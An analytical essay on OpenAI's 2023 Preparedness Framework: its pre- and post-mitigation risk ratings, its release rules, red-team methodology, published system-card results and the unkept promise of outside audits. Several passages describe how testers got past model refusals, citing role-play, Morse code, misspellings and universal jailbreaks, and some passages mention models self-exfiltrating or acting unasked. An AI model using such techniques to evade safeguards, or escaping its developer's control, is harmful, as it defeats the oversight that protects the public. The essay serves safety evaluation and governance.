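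The red team must be at least as capable and well resourced as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues propose paying it large sums for success and excluding anyone who would gain from the safeguards appearing to work, such as company shareholders. They also warn developers against training the safeguards on the team's attacks, beyond the routine repairs that would happen after release, because the safeguards may become good at stopping only these testers.

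The method handles account bans separately. If the developer kept banning the red team, its members would spend their time on new accounts and find fewer weaknesses. In the main test, they therefore keep their accounts, and the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal routes that testers can't take. This measures the effect of bans, which OpenAI's method would have missed.

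Clymer and colleagues convert the hours into risk with a simple model:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of misuse attempts expected in a year, and *D* is the damage each successful attempt causes. *p*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time attackers are prepared to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. An "attempt" means a whole project lasting more than two weeks, not a single request as in the example above.

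In the risk model, safeguards make every step slower. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected AI model needs 30 days to reach a one-in-ten chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60. Reaching the same chance now takes 90 days, and attackers who would give up before then no longer reach it. The developer calculates the risk with the protected AI model and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released one.

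Most of these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon next year or how patient they will be, and Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, "some of which are false", including that attempts are independent of one another, and say that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The model seems more useful for comparing sets of safeguards than for proving that risk is below a fixed number of deaths. Still, a developer using it has to state what it believes about attackers, which it doesn't have to do when it assigns a level of "Medium".

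Testing also has to continue after release, when far more people start looking for weaknesses than any company could hire. Feakins and colleagues call this "among the most basic principles of safety engineering". Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working for as long as the model is available and be allowed to search the internet for other people's methods. The developer would have to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. In one simulation where all safeguards suddenly failed, the risk took three months to cross the chosen threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month was therefore fast enough, but this result depends heavily on how long attackers take. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that an attacker could cause within days.

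The UK institute adds that outsiders should either gather the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. OpenAI's 2023 framework had some of these elements. In it, OpenAI promised independent audits of the Scorecard tests and the corresponding mitigations, and continued monitoring of misuse. The framework lacked a measure of how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and a way to count safeguards outside the model.

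### How well safeguards have held in practice

In May 2024, the UK institute reported that all the language models it had tested were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

By the end of 2025 the best safeguards were much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed about forty times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. A rating based on whether a jailbreak is possible at all would treat the two models the same, even though an attacker with only a few hours would find the later one much harder to jailbreak for those requests.

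The gains are also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that getting past a model's safeguards took hours for requests about biological misuse but minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the improvement to deliberate work by the companies. He also found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that a smarter model will be better protected. Davies noted that a model may look very robust in its system card, the document a company publishes with its safety tests, because the company has hardened it against a subset of requests. Users then quickly find others that it handles badly. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI rates each category separately, since strong protection in biology is weak evidence of strong protection in persuasion.

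Safeguards still differed widely between companies in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack the team ran.

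That result covers only those attacks and that budget. Bowen and colleagues note that a post-mitigation test also gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a commentary by researchers in AI Frontiers, discusses reported jailbreaks of both models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. It describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber requests.

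## How the two ratings decided release and further development

OpenAI's 2023 framework tied the two ratings to three rules, which the company called safety baselines. The security rule used the pre-mitigation rating and required OpenAI to strengthen its defenses against theft once a model reached High in any category. The deployment and development rules used the post-mitigation rating. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or below in every category.

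### What the rules required

The security rule was meant to stop people from getting around OpenAI's safeguards by stealing the model. OpenAI listed steps that this "might require", such as giving only named people access to the weights and algorithmic secrets, or running the model only in restricted environments, but it made none of them compulsory. The company's Security team both implemented the controls and assessed them, and the framework set no standard that an outsider could check.

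The pre-mitigation rating also affected release. OpenAI restated the deployment rule as a promise to hold back any model rated High before mitigation until safeguards lowered its rating to Medium. A High pre-mitigation rating therefore required OpenAI to show that its safeguards worked, and the post-mitigation rating recorded whether it had.

The deployment rule covered only releases "for external impact". If a model was still rated High after mitigation, OpenAI couldn't offer it to customers, but the rule didn't prevent its own engineers from using it. The security rule might limit how many of them had access.

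All three rules applied both to models that had reached the level in question and to models that OpenAI forecast would reach it. The safeguards had to be ready by the time the model reached that level. Suppose OpenAI predicted in March that a model in training would be High by September. It would have to start preparing the safeguards, but on the most natural reading of the rules it could still release a Medium version in June.

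OpenAI exempted "safety-enhancing development" from the development rule, since making a dangerous model safer may require more training. It gave no test for telling this apart from work that makes the model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it safer for most users but also more useful to an attacker.

If a model reached Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also needed "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". An aligned model acts as its developers intend. Most of the framework concerns people who misuse a model, but this requirement concerns a model that might, for instance, attack a computer network without being asked. Safeguards that lowered the post-mitigation rating didn't remove the requirement, because it depended on the pre-mitigation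 rating.

### What each pair of ratings allowed

The table below shows the results of these rules for a model's worst category. It omits pairs in which the risk level is higher after mitigation than before, since safeguards should not make a model more dangerous.

| Before mitigation | After mitigation | Release | Further development | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Low or Medium | Yes | Yes | None |
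| High | Low or Medium | Yes | Yes | Hardened security |
| High | High | No | Yes | Hardened security |
| Critical | Low or Medium | Yes | Yes | Hardened security, evidence of alignment |
| Critical | High | No | Yes | Hardened security, evidence of alignment |
| Critical | Critical | No | Safety work only | Hardened security, evidence of alignment |

The deployment rule set no limit on how dangerous a model could be without its safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model that was Critical before mitigation. Even a model that could help anyone create a known biological weapon would qualify if safeguards lowered its rating two levels, to Medium, and OpenAI met the other requirements. The company may not have had this case in mind, because its discussion of Critical models is mostly about getting them down to High so that development can continue.

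If a model was rated High both before and after mitigation, OpenAI could keep making it more capable but couldn't release it. This gave the company a commercial reason to improve the safeguards, which it could do while it continued training the model.

### Safeguards for a model still in training

To apply the development rule, OpenAI needed a post-mitigation rating for models that it hadn't finished training. It planned to test checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. But many safeguards don't apply at this stage. An unreleased model has no customers, so the company has no accounts to ban or customer requests to filter. Developers also usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

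OpenAI divided mitigations into containment measures, which reduce the risks of possessing a dangerous model, and deployment mitigations, which reduce the risks of using one. OpenAI's February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, lists containment measures such as compartmentalization (splitting up access within the company) and restricting access to trusted users. Its deployment mitigations include refusals, data redaction, usage monitoring and enforcement. Data redaction seems misplaced in that group, because a developer must remove dangerous texts before the model trains on them.

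During training, a developer therefore has to rely mostly on containment. Suppose a half-trained model reaches Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI might move it to an isolated network, let only a dozen employees run it and require a second person to approve each session. These measures wouldn't change the model's performance on a hacking test, so the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether they had reduced the risk to High.

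The security rule complicates that judgment because OpenAI would already have hardened its security when the model reached High. The framework does not specify whether those measures could count again toward lowering a Critical model to High. It would make more sense to count only measures added afterwards, since the model became Critical despite the earlier ones.

In the model autonomy category, the definition of Critical depends partly on security. A model is Critical if it can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", which means copying itself out of the company's systems. If OpenAI improved its security enough to prevent this, the model would no longer be Critical on that ground. But a model is also Critical if it can do AI research fully autonomously, and better security doesn't remove that ability. OpenAI could block the model from doing research, though that may be what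 the company would most want it to do.

### OpenAI's two example scenarios

OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented cases. In one, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached High in persuasion, the level at which OpenAI thought a model could "dramatically affect elections". The case then proceeds as follows:

1. The team records the new pre-mitigation level in its monthly report and includes the evidence.
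2. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which triggers the security and deployment rules. OpenAI must now protect the model from anyone likely to want to steal it, probably including foreign disinformation groups.
3. The Preparedness team consults other teams and proposes safeguards, and the advisory group agrees.
4. The company's leadership accepts both the rating and the plan, and the board does not overrule it.
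5. Further tests put the model at High before mitigation and Medium after it. The result holds for the rest of development, an outside audit confirms it, and OpenAI approves the release.

The model's pre-mitigation level stays at High throughout, and OpenAI releases the model because of the safeguards. The audit is not guaranteed, because OpenAI assumed that "qualified and effective auditors can be found" and gave no alternative in case they could not.

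The other case starts when the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models. The team forecasts that, with this technique, a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. It asks for a fast track, the procedure for urgent risks. The advisory group and the CEO accept the forecast, so OpenAI may not continue training the model until it has safeguards that will keep the post-mitigation level at High or below. The company must also protect the model against "all newly relevant actors", which would presumably include better-resourced thieves. The CEO approves a plan, and monthly tests show that the safeguards are sufficient. After an audit, development can continue, but OpenAI still can't release the model because it is High after mitigation.

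The scenario is unclear about when training has to stop. Under the development rule, OpenAI had until the model reached Critical to put safeguards in place, but in the scenario the forecast alone is enough to stop training. The scenario then requires an audit before any development that would take the model to Critical, which suggests that earlier training could continue. The two readings could differ by months of work. Stopping at once is safer because forecasts can be wrong and a model might become Critical between two monthly tests.

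The scenario also leaves out the alignment condition. OpenAI expects the model to be Critical before mitigation, so it should need dependable evidence that the model won't launch attacks unasked, but nobody in the scenario looks for any. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called the condition "very frustrating" because OpenAI hadn't explained how to check it or how certain the company had to be. He thought a model that truly met it would be close to safe, but that meeting it would probably be difficult and that OpenAI "clearly wasn't taking it seriously". Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously OpenAI took the condition, but its absence from the one scenario where it should apply supports his complaint.

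### Who made the decisions

Everyone agrees in both scenarios, so neither shows what would happen in a dispute. OpenAI's CEO, or someone the CEO designated, had the final say unless the board intervened.

The Preparedness team, which Mądry led when OpenAI published the framework, ran the tests and maintained the Scorecard. It sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. The group assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI wanted these recommendations to disrupt its work as little as possible without compromising safety, and called pausing deployment or development a "last resort".

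The advisory group had little independence from the people it advised. Leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and the chair made the group's final decisions. Membership rotated every year, though leadership could reappoint members. OpenAI said that leadership could act without the group, which did not have "the ability to 'filibuster'".

The advisory group could recommend changing a rating on the Scorecard, but leadership decided whether to accept the change. If the Preparedness team found that a model's pre-mitigation risk was High and the CEO disagreed, the official rating could stay at Medium. OpenAI could then release the model without showing that its safeguards worked.

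The board could reverse such a decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI also promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked, so it should have been able to see that the Preparedness team disagreed. Outside audits were another possible check, but leadership had the final say on these too, subject to the board.

Giving leadership the final decision makes it clear who is responsible, but the CEO of an AI company faces strong pressure to release products. OpenAI recognized the general problem and planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test its responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

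OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the board the power to reverse leadership's decisions but included no committee to oversee releases. The board gained a more direct role through its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI said the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until the company had resolved any safety concerns. OpenAI did not describe a similar power to delay further development.

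### The confusion over the Medium threshold

Stein-Perlman notes that only the High and Critical thresholds triggered a response, so the three rules applied in the same way to Low and Medium models. The Medium level could still be a useful warning, since OpenAI wanted to track smaller increases in risk to prepare for larger ones.

In its *OpenAI safety update*, a blog post published on May 21, 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI (2024) said it would not release a new model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards had brought the post-mitigation score "back to 'Medium'". OpenAI probably meant a model that had risen above Medium and into High. Crossing the Medium threshold would normally mean rising from Low to Medium, but the promise makes no sense on that reading, because OpenAI would be holding back a Medium model until it became Medium.

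The company made the same mistake on X two months later. On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to CEO Sam Altman asking about OpenAI's safety practices, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI posted a thread about its safety work the next day, according to AiNews.com's *OpenAI Shares Safety Updates Following Whistleblower Complaints*. The thread may have been a response to the letter, according to The Decoder.

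DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) quotes OpenAI as promising not to release a model that "crosses a 'medium' risk threshold until we're confident we can do so safely". This wording does not mention bringing the score back to Medium, so readers could not tell that OpenAI meant a High rating.

Stein-Perlman objected to both statements at the time. They made the policy sound stricter than it was by implying that a Medium model needed additional safeguards before release. The three rules required none for a model that was Medium before mitigation. OpenAI probably made an honest mistake, since anyone could compare its statements with the published framework. But an accurate description mattered because the thread appeared while senators were questioning whether the company kept its safety promises.

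OpenAI stated both the deployment and development rules correctly in February 2025. Two months later, Fortune (2025) summarized the old policy as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". This summary gives the correct limit but omits that it applied to the rating after mitigation. The model in OpenAI's persuasion scenario was rated High before mitigation, and OpenAI could still release it.

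## What the published ratings showed

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI published no rating above Medium, either before or after mitigation. The ratings therefore include no case like the persuasion scenario, in which safeguards allow the company to release a model rated High before mitigation.

The levels below appear in four OpenAI system cards: the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the *o1 System Card* (2024), the o3-mini card (January 2025), and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). GPT-4o is a chat model that handles text and audio. The o1 models and o3-mini reason at length before they answer. Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

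| Model | Date of card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy | Levels that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Borderline Medium | Low | Before mitigation |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Before mitigation, as restated in the December card |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Both, identical |
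| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Both, identical |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | One level, described as post-mitigation |

OpenAI also published system cards for Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in January 2025 and for GPT-4.5 in February. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 brought no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models. The record ends in April 2025, when OpenAI published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its first under the revised framework.

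A model's overall rating was its highest level in any category, so GPT-4o counted as Medium because of persuasion alone. Six months later, deep research was Medium in all four categories. OpenAI gave these reasons for the Medium ratings:

- **CBRN.** The o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.
- **Persuasion.** People compared the models' arguments with replies from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. They found the models more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time.
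- **Model autonomy.** OpenAI raised this level for o3-mini because of its better coding and research engineering. Deep research then solved 68% of a set of real software problems, 20 points more than o1.
- **Cybersecurity.** With twelve attempts per puzzle and no web access, deep research solved 47% of professional-level hacking puzzles. The figures for o1 and o3-mini were 13% and 21%, on slightly different versions of the set.

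The cybersecurity result shows how hard it is for an outsider to check a rating. With web access, deep research solved 70% of the professional puzzles. OpenAI said this was still below its threshold for High but did not say what score would have reached it. Part of the gain from web access came from looking up published solutions. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate for a single try fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, about the same as without web access.

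### One level instead of two

In February 2025, OpenAI described its Scorecard as measuring risk both before and after safety measures. But the Scorecard it published for deep research gave one level per category, as did the one for o1. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a two-column Scorecard for any real model, so the mock version in the 2023 framework appears to be the only public example.

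For o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI gave both levels in the text of the system cards. The Safety Advisory Group set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution". This gave the safeguards no credit for reducing risk, so readers could not tell from the post-mitigation ratings whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI had little need to find out under its own rules, because a model rated Medium before mitigation already qualified for release.

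The deep research card has the opposite gap. OpenAI called the four Medium levels post-mitigation but didn't state the pre-mitigation levels, even though the security rule depended on them. Deep research was also the model closest to High in biology, so its pre-mitigation levels would have been especially useful.

OpenAI counted safeguards toward the rating in one part of the o1 assessment. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons talked with a version of o1 that had no refusal training, and they rated each conversation on the framework's scale. Of the 42 conversations, 32 ended up Low and 10 Medium. The version with safeguards then refused every prompt rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated it Low for nuclear and radiological weapons. The CBRN category as a whole stayed at Medium because of biological risk.

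OpenAI treated refusals inconsistently. It lowered the nuclear weapons rating to Low because of refusals, but left the biology rating unchanged even though the safeguarded o1 also refused many biological questions. OpenAI should either have given refusals some weight in biology too or, if it doubted that they would hold up against a determined attacker, kept the nuclear rating as it was.

These conversations also produced the only individual High ratings in the o1 and o3-mini assessments. Specialists initially rated four of the o1 conversations High, and ten specialists initially rated 8 of 123 o3-mini conversations High. Additional reviewers lowered all twelve ratings. They may well have been right, but for o1, OpenAI sent only conversations rated High or above for a second review, so the procedure could not correct ratings that were too low.

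### Which versions OpenAI tested, and when it told the public

OpenAI's pre-mitigation models were research versions that it never released. They went through different post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, without the additional safety training. For o3-mini, OpenAI trained the pre-mitigation version to help even when the answer would be unsafe. The post-mitigation version included the safety training.

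This definition is narrower than the framework's list of mitigations, and in practice the comparison was mostly between a model that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't. OpenAI said it had removed sensitive CBRN material from o1's training data, but both versions had presumably learned from the filtered data, since OpenAI distinguished them only by their later training. It also listed automated filters, monitoring and account suspensions among o1's safeguards, but did not say that any of them were active during the post-mitigation tests.

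OpenAI ran the Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1, then made the model better at following instructions and formats before releasing it. It judged that the results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the tests in the card were largely not run on o1 itself. He asked OpenAI which results came from the full model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

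His objection is partly valid for cybersecurity. The near-final o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking puzzles while o1-preview solved 25%, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI improved instruction-following before the release, so the released o1 might have scored higher than the version in the card. The rating would probably still have been Low, since OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low.

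OpenAI tested the released version of o3-mini on nearly everything except outside red teaming and two persuasion tests. For deep research, it tested the final model.

OpenAI published two of the cards after people were already using the products. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card in August. It opened deep research to Pro subscribers at the start of February 2025 and published the card on February 25, before expanding access, as it had promised. Pro users had the product for about three weeks before the public could read that it was OpenAI's first model rated Medium in cybersecurity.

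The 2023 rules required a rating before release but did not require a published card. OpenAI said it had completed Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It then did more human and automated testing for selected risks before the wider release, so some of the safety evidence came after the first customers had access.

### The biological threat questions

The effect of safeguards is clearest in a test of long-form questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing more of the agent), formulation and release. OpenAI calls the last four the physical steps.

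OpenAI used the pre-mitigation version of its o1-preview model to grade the answers, probably because a version with refusal training might decline to assess the material. A biosecurity expert checked that the grades were reasonable, and OpenAI adjusted the grader and the marking scheme in response.

Without safeguards or web access, deep research scored above 20% in every category. With safeguards, it scored 0% on all four physical steps because it refused to answer. OpenAI reported the same pattern for o3-mini. On each physical step, the version without safeguards either scored above 20% or doubled GPT-4o's pass rate, while the version with safeguards reliably refused. Without safeguards, o1 also did well on these steps but poorly on ideation.

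In a related test, OpenAI collected thousands of judgments from 46 biology experts, who compared a model's answer with one by a human expert with internet access. OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring ones in its GPT-4o evaluations. The judges preferred the unprotected o1 for accuracy in 75% of comparisons, for clarity in 69% and for ease of carrying out the procedure in 80%. OpenAI left out the overall results for the protected versions because they consistently refused at certain stages.

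Deep research dropped to 0% because it refused to answer, not because it lost its knowledge of biology. The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions both scored 90% with web access on a set of 1,520 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

The 0% also measures refusals only under favorable conditions. OpenAI didn't report trying to jailbreak the model on these questions, although the framework called for testing the worst known case after mitigation as well as before. Its other tests suggest that some attempts would have succeeded. Outside testers got past some of deep research's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. On a standard set of jailbreaks, deep research avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 99% for o1. Against the most effective tenth of those jailbreaks for each prompt, o3-mini gave safe answers 73% of the time. These figures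 aren't specific to biology, but they make Medium a more sensible rating than Low, which a score of 0% might suggest.

### Higher scores with safeguards

In several tests, the post-mitigation version did better than the pre-mitigation version, which should rarely happen if safeguards were the only difference between them. Other gaps between the two versions have no stated cause.

| Test | Model | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
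|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | o3-mini | 18% | 23% |
| Finding an Ebola genome sequence online | o1-preview | 0% | 100% |
| Persuading another model to hand over money | o1 | 24% | 27% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Deep research with web access | 62% | 55% |
| Ordering synthetic DNA through a browser | o3-mini | 92% | 0% |

OpenAI did not explain the ProtocolQA result. The set has 108 questions, so a five-point gap is five or six questions and could be partly chance. But the protected o1 also did slightly better than the unprotected one on this test, and the protected versions of deep research scored highest of the models OpenAI compared, at 27% and 28%.

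In the money test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from GPT-4o, which has just received an imaginary $100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each version. Mitigations clearly reduced the amount that o1-preview and o1-mini obtained, but OpenAI called the effect on o1 "less clear". With mitigations, o1 more often got GPT-4o to pay but obtained less money overall, 4% of the total available compared with 5% without them.

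The Ebola result is harder to explain by chance. OpenAI labels the figures for both online tasks as success rates over ten runs and also as "pass@10", which usually means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the figures are pass@10, 100% doesn't mean that the model succeeded every time. But under either reading, the unprotected o1-preview never found the sequence, and safety training seems unlikely to teach a model to navigate a genetic database.

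The most likely explanation is that the two versions differed in more than their safeguards. Because they went through different post-training, the released model may have learned to follow instructions or use tools better. These training differences also make the drops in score hard to interpret. Refusals may explain why o3-mini's success rate at ordering DNA fell from 92% to 0%, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and o1-mini with its safeguards in place scored 100% on the same task. The seven-point drop in virology could come from refusals, some loss of ability or an unrelated difference in training.

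OpenAI sometimes dealt with this by using whichever version did better. The main chart for o1's tests of independent computer work shows the higher of the two pass rates. For several persuasion tests of deep research, OpenAI plotted only the released model, reasoning that it didn't refuse and so already showed its full ability. This is sensible when the aim is to find out how dangerous a model could be, but it means a pre-mitigation rating could be based on post-mitigation scores.

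OpenAI also adjusted settings and tools to improve results on hacking and software tasks without web access, but only for the unprotected version of the deep research model. This makes the estimate of the model's ability more reliable, but it makes the gap between the two versions' scores a poorer measure of what the safeguards achieved.

### Whether any release depended on safeguards

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini Medium before mitigation, so they already met the deployment rule. None of these releases appears to have depended on mitigations to lower a High rating to Medium.

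OpenAI didn't publish pre-mitigation levels for deep research, but the evidence suggests they were Medium. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that none of the versions it tested reached High. In biology, specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, worked through 31 scenarios for designing new threats with the unprotected model, and none reached High. They found the model better than o1 at connecting ideas from different sources, but it never proposed a threat that was both new and feasible.

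The April 2025 framework supports the same conclusion for the whole period, including Operator and GPT-4.5. In it, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It said these limitations had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy.

That statement is somewhat stronger than the ratings behind it. OpenAI found that o1 could help an expert plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which sounds like it contributes to severe risk. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also described its test results as only a lower bound, so they couldn't establish that the models were safe.

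OpenAI's models were also getting closer to a High rating in biology. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that o1 couldn't enable non-experts to create biological threats because the work requires laboratory skills that the models "cannot replace". In the o3-mini card the following month, the wording became "cannot yet replace". By late February, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, a capability that would have meant a High rating.

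The tests were not well suited to measuring such a small margin. A commenter on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post about o1-preview, wrote that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. By early 2025, OpenAI's models were passing many of its tests. The pre-mitigation version of o3-mini beat most individual experts on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and both versions matched the expert average on a separate test of laboratory protocols. On ProtocolQA, the main exception, deep research scored 28% and the median expert scored 42%.

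For deep research, OpenAI also relied on experts, who concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This conclusion is directly relevant to the 2023 definition of High, which required a model's help to enable anyone with basic training to create a threat. But the experts based their conclusion on OpenAI's test results and their own limited use of both versions, not on a trial with novices.

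OpenAI may still have been right to rate deep research Medium, because novices would also have needed materials, equipment and practice. It didn't treat a model as High until July 2025, three months after it stopped using separate pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings, so it never had to show under the 2023 rule that safeguards could bring a High model down to Medium.

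## Did rating after safeguards make the thresholds easier to satisfy?

In one sense, rating after safeguards made the thresholds easier to satisfy by definition. If safeguards never raise a model's risk level, a rule that allows release at a post-mitigation rating of Medium or below allows every model that the same rule would allow using pre-mitigation ratings, plus any High or Critical model whose safeguards bring it down to Medium or below. Whether OpenAI's rule was too lenient depends on whether those extra models would have been as safe as their post-mitigation ratings suggested.

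Several critics of the 2023 framework gave reasons to doubt it. Put together, their points form this argument:

1. OpenAI's decision to release a model depended only on its post-mitigation rating.
2. OpenAI chose the safeguards, ran the tests and assigned the rating.
3. Training a model against a known test can lower its score without reducing what a determined user can get from it.
4. OpenAI could therefore rate a model of any capability Medium and release it.

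Part of the conclusion just describes the rule, under which even a model rated Critical before mitigation could qualify for release. The damaging part is the suggestion that a model could receive an unjustified Medium rating.

### What the pre-mitigation rating still required

The deployment rule used only the post-mitigation rating, but safeguards could not remove the requirements set by the pre-mitigation rating. Before mitigation, a model rated High needed hardened security, and one rated Critical also needed evidence of alignment.

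These duties only partly answer the criticism. Better security makes a model harder to steal, but doesn't stop a customer from getting past its refusals. OpenAI also didn't say which attackers its security had to stop, as Akash Wasil pointed out in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024). He noted that Anthropic had promised, for its next tier of models, that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that even states would need to spend heavily to do so. He wanted OpenAI to be able to stop non-state attackers before it developed a High model, and states before it developed a Critical one.

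SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, sent OpenAI an assessment that called for stricter security. It proposed "Google-level" security for training Medium models and "military-level" security for High ones. OpenAI's security rule started at High, so it never applied to the models whose ratings OpenAI published. SaferAI's proposal would have covered all of them.

The pre-mitigation rating is also relevant to the release decision itself, because safeguards can fail. If they fail with probability *q*, then

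expected harm = *q* × (harm without safeguards) + (1 − *q*) × (harm with safeguards)

Two models with the same post-mitigation rating can be very different risks to release, because their safeguards might fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both models are Medium after mitigation, with an expected harm of 1 unit while their safeguards hold. Without safeguards, one would cause 100 units of harm and the other, a Critical model, would cause 10,000. If each set of safeguards has a 1% chance of failing, the expected harm is about 2 units for the first model and 101 for the second. OpenAI could have addressed this by requiring stronger evidence about the safeguards on more dangerous models, but its release rule made no such distinction apart from the alignment condition for Critical models.

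### The promise of outside audits

In 2023, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. This addressed the complaint that OpenAI was grading its own work. The promise covered both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings and wasn't limited to dangerous models.

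OpenAI's commitment to audits was also loose. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, and OpenAI's leadership or board could request one. OpenAI set no minimum frequency and didn't promise to publish the results. When the policy came out, Stein-Perlman quoted the passage on audits in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023) as OpenAI's only relevant statement on outside assessment of unreleased models. He wanted a stronger commitment.

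OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such audit in the sixteen months before it replaced the two ratings. It didn't mention an audit of the Scorecard in its February 2025 progress report, which would have been an obvious place to do so. In that report, OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, as partners in assessing frontier risks, and said the US and UK government institutes had tested o1-preview and o1. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a collection of company transparency reports, OpenAI describes the work of outside assessors as "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

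Outside testing is useful, but it isn't the audit that OpenAI promised. An outside tester usually runs its own tests and reports what the model can do, whereas an auditor would check whether OpenAI ran its tests properly and whether the results justified the rating. If METR finds that a model is poor at working independently, that supports a Low rating for autonomy, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's biology tests were sound or whether the model's refusals were reliable.

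In a note on its role, METR wrote that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations, done under nondisclosure agreements and with no formal expectation that the findings would affect release decisions. The GPT-4 work came before the 2023 framework, but METR also describes later work partly as a pilot. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists joint evaluations of o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4.5 from the period when the framework was in force, and states that one purpose of such work is to try out arrangements for third-party evaluators.

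After dropping the two ratings, OpenAI made a similar distinction in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It separates independent evaluations, which "supplement" the company's own, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders examine how OpenAI tests a model and interprets the results. A methodology review is close to what OpenAI promised in 2023. OpenAI's example of such a review is the one for gpt-oss in summer 2025, which came too late to check any pre-mitigation or post-mitigation rating. METR took part in that review and never learned what result would have counted as High.

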